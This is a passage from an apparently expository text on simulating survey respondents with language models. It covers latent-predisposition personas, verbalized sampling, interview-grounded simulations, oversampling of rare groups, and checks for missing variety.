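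Bang and colleagues confirmed this by making the same personas answer consistently. They measured correlation error, the overall distance between the simulated and human tables of correlations. Two separate samples of real people differ by 1.10 on this measure. With Qwen, the error rose from 1.46–1.87 for the noisy versions to 2.24–2.54 for the consistent ones. The other open model, Gemma-4-26B, gave fairly consistent answers under most of the remedies, but all except one of them left the correlations between unrelated issues about 1.7 to 2 times as high as among people.

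### Giving simulated people lasting opinions

Bang and colleagues' own method, latent-predisposition personas, gives simulated people different opinions before asking them anything. It starts with an ordinary description of a person's demographics and party, then adds five steps:

1. A random draw decides how much the person follows politics. A quarter follow it very closely, 35 per cent somewhat and 40 per cent rarely.
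2. Six values, including tradition, security and personal success, each get a random level of importance.
3. For each issue, a draw from a bell curve decides how far the person departs from others with the same general politics. The most engaged people never depart. The middle group does so on about half of issues, usually slightly, and the least engaged on about four-fifths, often by a lot.
4. The language model gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers sharpen these probabilities by raising them to a power of about 6.7 and rescaling them, so that 50, 30 and 20 per cent become about 97, 3 and 0.2 per cent.
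5. Calibration moves the simulated answers up or down the scale until the totals match published survey results, either for everyone or for each party. It largely preserves the order of the simulated people, so someone who was more conservative than a neighbour usually remains so.

One resulting persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is noticeably more conservative on taxes, and more liberal on bank regulation, than people who share his general politics. Sharpening has the same effect as a very low temperature, which would normally make people with similar descriptions almost identical. Here the descriptions already differ, so sharpening mostly makes each person consistent.

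With Qwen and the survey described above, the new personas reached 95 per cent of human reliability with a correlation error of 1.68. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90 per cent of human reliability, their personas had an error of 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Their method also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of model and survey, although in two of them the lead could be due to chance.

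The content of the added details matters, since replacing them with hobbies and daily routines raised the error to 2.10. But the language model was not always essential. Bang and colleagues also applied the random departures directly to the probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt. At human-level reliability, Qwen's error was then 1.74, almost as low as with the full method. Gemma's was 2.46, compared with 1.70 for the full method, so the prompt made a large difference there.

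The gains were partial with GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed frontier model whose answer probabilities aren't available, so it can't be sharpened in this way. When the researchers calibrated only to national totals, the new personas did best, with an error of 2.47 against 3.91 for the alternative. When they calibrated to each party's totals, another type of persona did better, with an error of 1.91 against 2.22. GPT-6.1-Sol applied a stated departure to every question about an issue, which made answers within the issue too similar. The problem wasn't unreliability, since its answers were already at least as consistent as people's.

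The method also works only on the issues the researcher names. When the prompts described departures on three of the five issues, the correlations involving the other two were 1.53 times the human level, hardly better than the 1.55 for ordinary personas. The personas' reactions to news stories also remained exaggerated. Reading a story shifted real people's opinions on its topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. With Qwen, the shift was 0.64 for ordinary personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new ones.

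The most important limit is that the differences are invented. The simulated Democrats who disagree with their party on taxes will still disagree next week, but a random number generator chose them. If homeowners are the ones who disagree in reality, the simulation can't show it. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't match individual respondents.

### Asking for probabilities instead of one answer

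In another remedy, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five jokes with probabilities of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 per cent. The technique needs no retraining, and its inventors designed it to get around typicality bias, human raters' preference for familiar text.

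Asking for probabilities may add little to the benefit of asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list many answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities after the plain request and 87 per cent with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92 per cent after the plain request and 94 per cent with verbalized sampling.

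It matters that a program, rather than the model, makes the final choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that a model can state the right probabilities and still not follow them. One of the prompts it tested told the model to pick a random number and use it to choose an answer, but picking that number is itself a random choice the model has to make.

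To simulate a survey, a researcher can ask a model what share of people matching a description would choose each option, instead of asking for a single answer. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the American questions, the distance was between 0.056 and 0.090 when the models gave single answers, and between 0.011 and 0.023 when they gave probabilities. But smaller models sometimes couldn't follow the format, and 85 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the international questions were unusable.

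The improvement did not extend to individuals. Every model still gave people's real answers a lower probability, on the usual logarithmic score, than a demographic lookup table did. The change in over-determination differed between models. On the American survey, the median excess rose from 8.1 to 10.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 5.1 to 3.1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the probabilities models state with the probabilities that determine their answers. When three models simulated people from particular countries, the two differed on the most likely answer for 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions. The spread of the stated probabilities was much closer to that of real opinion. On a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split, people scored 0.77, the stated probabilities between 0.83 and 0.87, and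 those that determined the answers between 0.17 and 0.51.

A model that spreads its probabilities out can also score well by luck. When one model stated probabilities without being told which country to simulate, Mongolia was the second-closest match out of 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how evenly Mongolians' answers were spread, which makes any even guess look accurate.

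They propose mixing the two sets of probabilities:

mixture = w × (probabilities behind the answers) + (1 − w) × (stated probabilities)

They choose the weight w so that the mixture usually keeps the model's own most likely answer. Averaged over six models and three surveys, agreement with that answer rose from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, while the distance from real opinion grew from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent. The mixture is a sensible way to describe how a model will behave, but the stated probabilities are better for describing a population because they are closer to people's answers.

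Even perfect probabilities don't show who holds which opinion. If a model correctly puts the share of commuters in the bus town at 10 per cent, the modeller can pick the commuters at random once and keep them, so that the same people keep commuting. But because they were picked at random, the model can't show whether commuters live near the factory or whether the same people oppose a higher fare.

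### Starting with real people

Finding out who differs requires information about individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants also took surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

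In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used different parts of this information to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers withheld the answer to each target question and removed questions that closely resembled ones from the interview.

| Information about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
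| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, so demographics were almost no help in predicting individuals' answers. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographics and the consistency of people's own answers.

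They also restored much of the lost variety. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the human level, and the average correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among people. Noise can't explain this, because the predictions for individuals also improved. The short paragraphs produced the weakest correlations between questions but also the least accurate predictions, as noise would.

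In another test, Park and colleagues compared each simulation with one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with this generic version 75 per cent of the time and with the real person only 61 per cent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic version 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent of the time.

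In the money games, however, the fuller simulations predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did, perhaps because what people say about themselves poorly predicts how they act when money is at stake. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large study of other simulated individuals, used simulations with rich personal data, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues' results are strong evidence about survey attitudes, but they give little reason to expect the same accuracy for behaviour. After collecting the data, three of these researchers co-founded a company that sells simulations of people.

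Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, used existing records instead of new interviews. They gave a small open model about 175 survey answers from each of several thousand people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, then asked it to predict each person's answer to a question they had left out. Over 15 questions, the average share of answers in the wrong place fell from 42 per cent with demographics alone to 28 per cent with the survey answers.

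The simulations still gave too few very high or very low answers, and made too few mistakes. When asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10 per cent interest, nearly all the simulations based on demographics answered correctly. Those with full survey records made some human errors, such as forgetting the interest on the first year's interest, but far fewer than people did, and they didn't reproduce people's "don't know" answers. A bank that used the simulations to test a leaflet would overestimate how many customers understood it.

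Garzón and colleagues also repeated an earlier analysis of retirement saving in the United States. Only the simulations with full survey records gave statistically significant results for how knowledge, attitudes to risk and concern for the future combine. But one of these effects was in the opposite direction from the original analysis, and another did not appear there, so statistical significance alone is weak evidence that a simulation has recovered the right relationships.

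A researcher can also fine-tune a model on survey answers. Garzón and colleagues cite a study in which this reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46 per cent. In Park and colleagues' version, the result depended on what the model was given about each person. After training on other participants' answers to the same questions, an open model predicted answers correctly 75.2 per cent of the time when given interviews and surveys, but only 62.2 per cent when given demographics. Training did not help with the money games, where the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

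Statistical methods that need less computation are often competitive with language models when those training answers exist. Decision trees using demographics and survey answers reached 72.6 per cent in Park and colleagues' study, and a similar method predicted individuals better than the language model on 11 of Garzón and colleagues' 15 questions. Language models are more useful for questions that nobody has answered yet.

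Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, or about $63,000 in total, not counting recruitment and running the models. A random fifth of each interview still gave 67.1 per cent accuracy, so shorter interviews might work nearly as well if they cover as many topics. The expense makes sense if researchers will reuse the simulations for many questions, but asking the participants directly would be cheaper for a single question.

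### Repairing a model built from types

The simplest repair is to increase K, the number of types. The modeller doubles K, reruns the same scenarios and compares outcomes, such as the fare or the peak of an epidemic. If the difference is smaller than the error acceptable for the decision, K is probably large enough. This check can fail when thresholds matter, as in the riot, so a second test is to restore variety within the types and see whether the outcome changes.

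To restore variety, the modeller gives each member of a type a value drawn from the spread of values in that group. Members must keep their values throughout the run. Bang and colleagues tried a sampler, with no language model, that instead drew each answer afresh from the real distribution for the person's party. Every party's totals were right, but reliability was only 13 per cent of the human level, and correlations between unrelated issues were half as strong as among people. Copying a whole record from a randomly chosen real member of the group would preserve both the lasting differences and the combinations of traits.

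Random draws can still leave out a person on whom the outcome depends. Suppose the modeller splits Granovetter's crowd into five blocks of 20 and draws 20 thresholds at random from the first block's range of 0 to 19. The probability that nobody gets a threshold of 0 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent, and in those runs the riot never starts. Giving out each threshold exactly once reproduces the original crowd. But if real crowds form at random, the variation in results is realistic, and the modeller should report how often each result occurs instead of averaging them.

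The usual remedy for rare groups is to sample more of their members than their share of the population would give, then count each member for less in the totals. In the city of 8.4 million, a random sample of 300 would probably miss all 8,400 people with the unusual trait. A modeller could instead draw 50 agents from that group and 250 from everyone else. Each of the 50 would stand for 168 people, and each of the others for about 33,600. Estimates for the rest of the city would be about 10 per cent less precise, because they would use 250 agents instead of 300.

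Chen and colleagues sampled this way so their comparisons would cover education levels, races and countries well. Reweighting the groups to their true sizes barely changed how closely the simulated totals matched the survey. When a model's agents interact, the weights must apply to contacts as well as totals. Otherwise the 50 agents would spread a disease or an opinion as if they were a sixth of the city.

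Oversampling a group requires a way to find its members, which nobody had for the superspreaders in the SARS epidemic. It also requires real information about the group's members. Asking a language model for fifty answers from one minority persona adds no evidence about the minority.

### Checks for missing variety

Chen and colleagues recommend testing simulated respondents against real answers before relying on them, and reporting results for individuals, groups and totals separately. When they reversed the order of the answer options on the American survey, about 10 per cent of two Claude models' predictions changed, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when they repeated the same prompt. The table includes that test and others for simulated respondents and models built from types.

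| Check | Loss or error it can detect |
|---|---|
| Compare the spread of answers within each group with real data | Members of a group are too alike |
| Compare how much of the variance each group label explains | Groups are too stereotyped |
| Compare the correlations between unrelated traits or opinions | Unusual combinations are missing |
| Ask the same simulated people again, with the questions reworded | Differences between people are only noise |
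| Test predictions for individuals against a demographic lookup table | The model adds nothing about individuals |
| Count the people at the extremes, then rerun with a rare group oversampled | The tail is missing |
| Double the number of types, then add variety within them | Differences that drive the outcome are missing |
| Reverse the order of the answer options | Answers depend on the prompt's layout |
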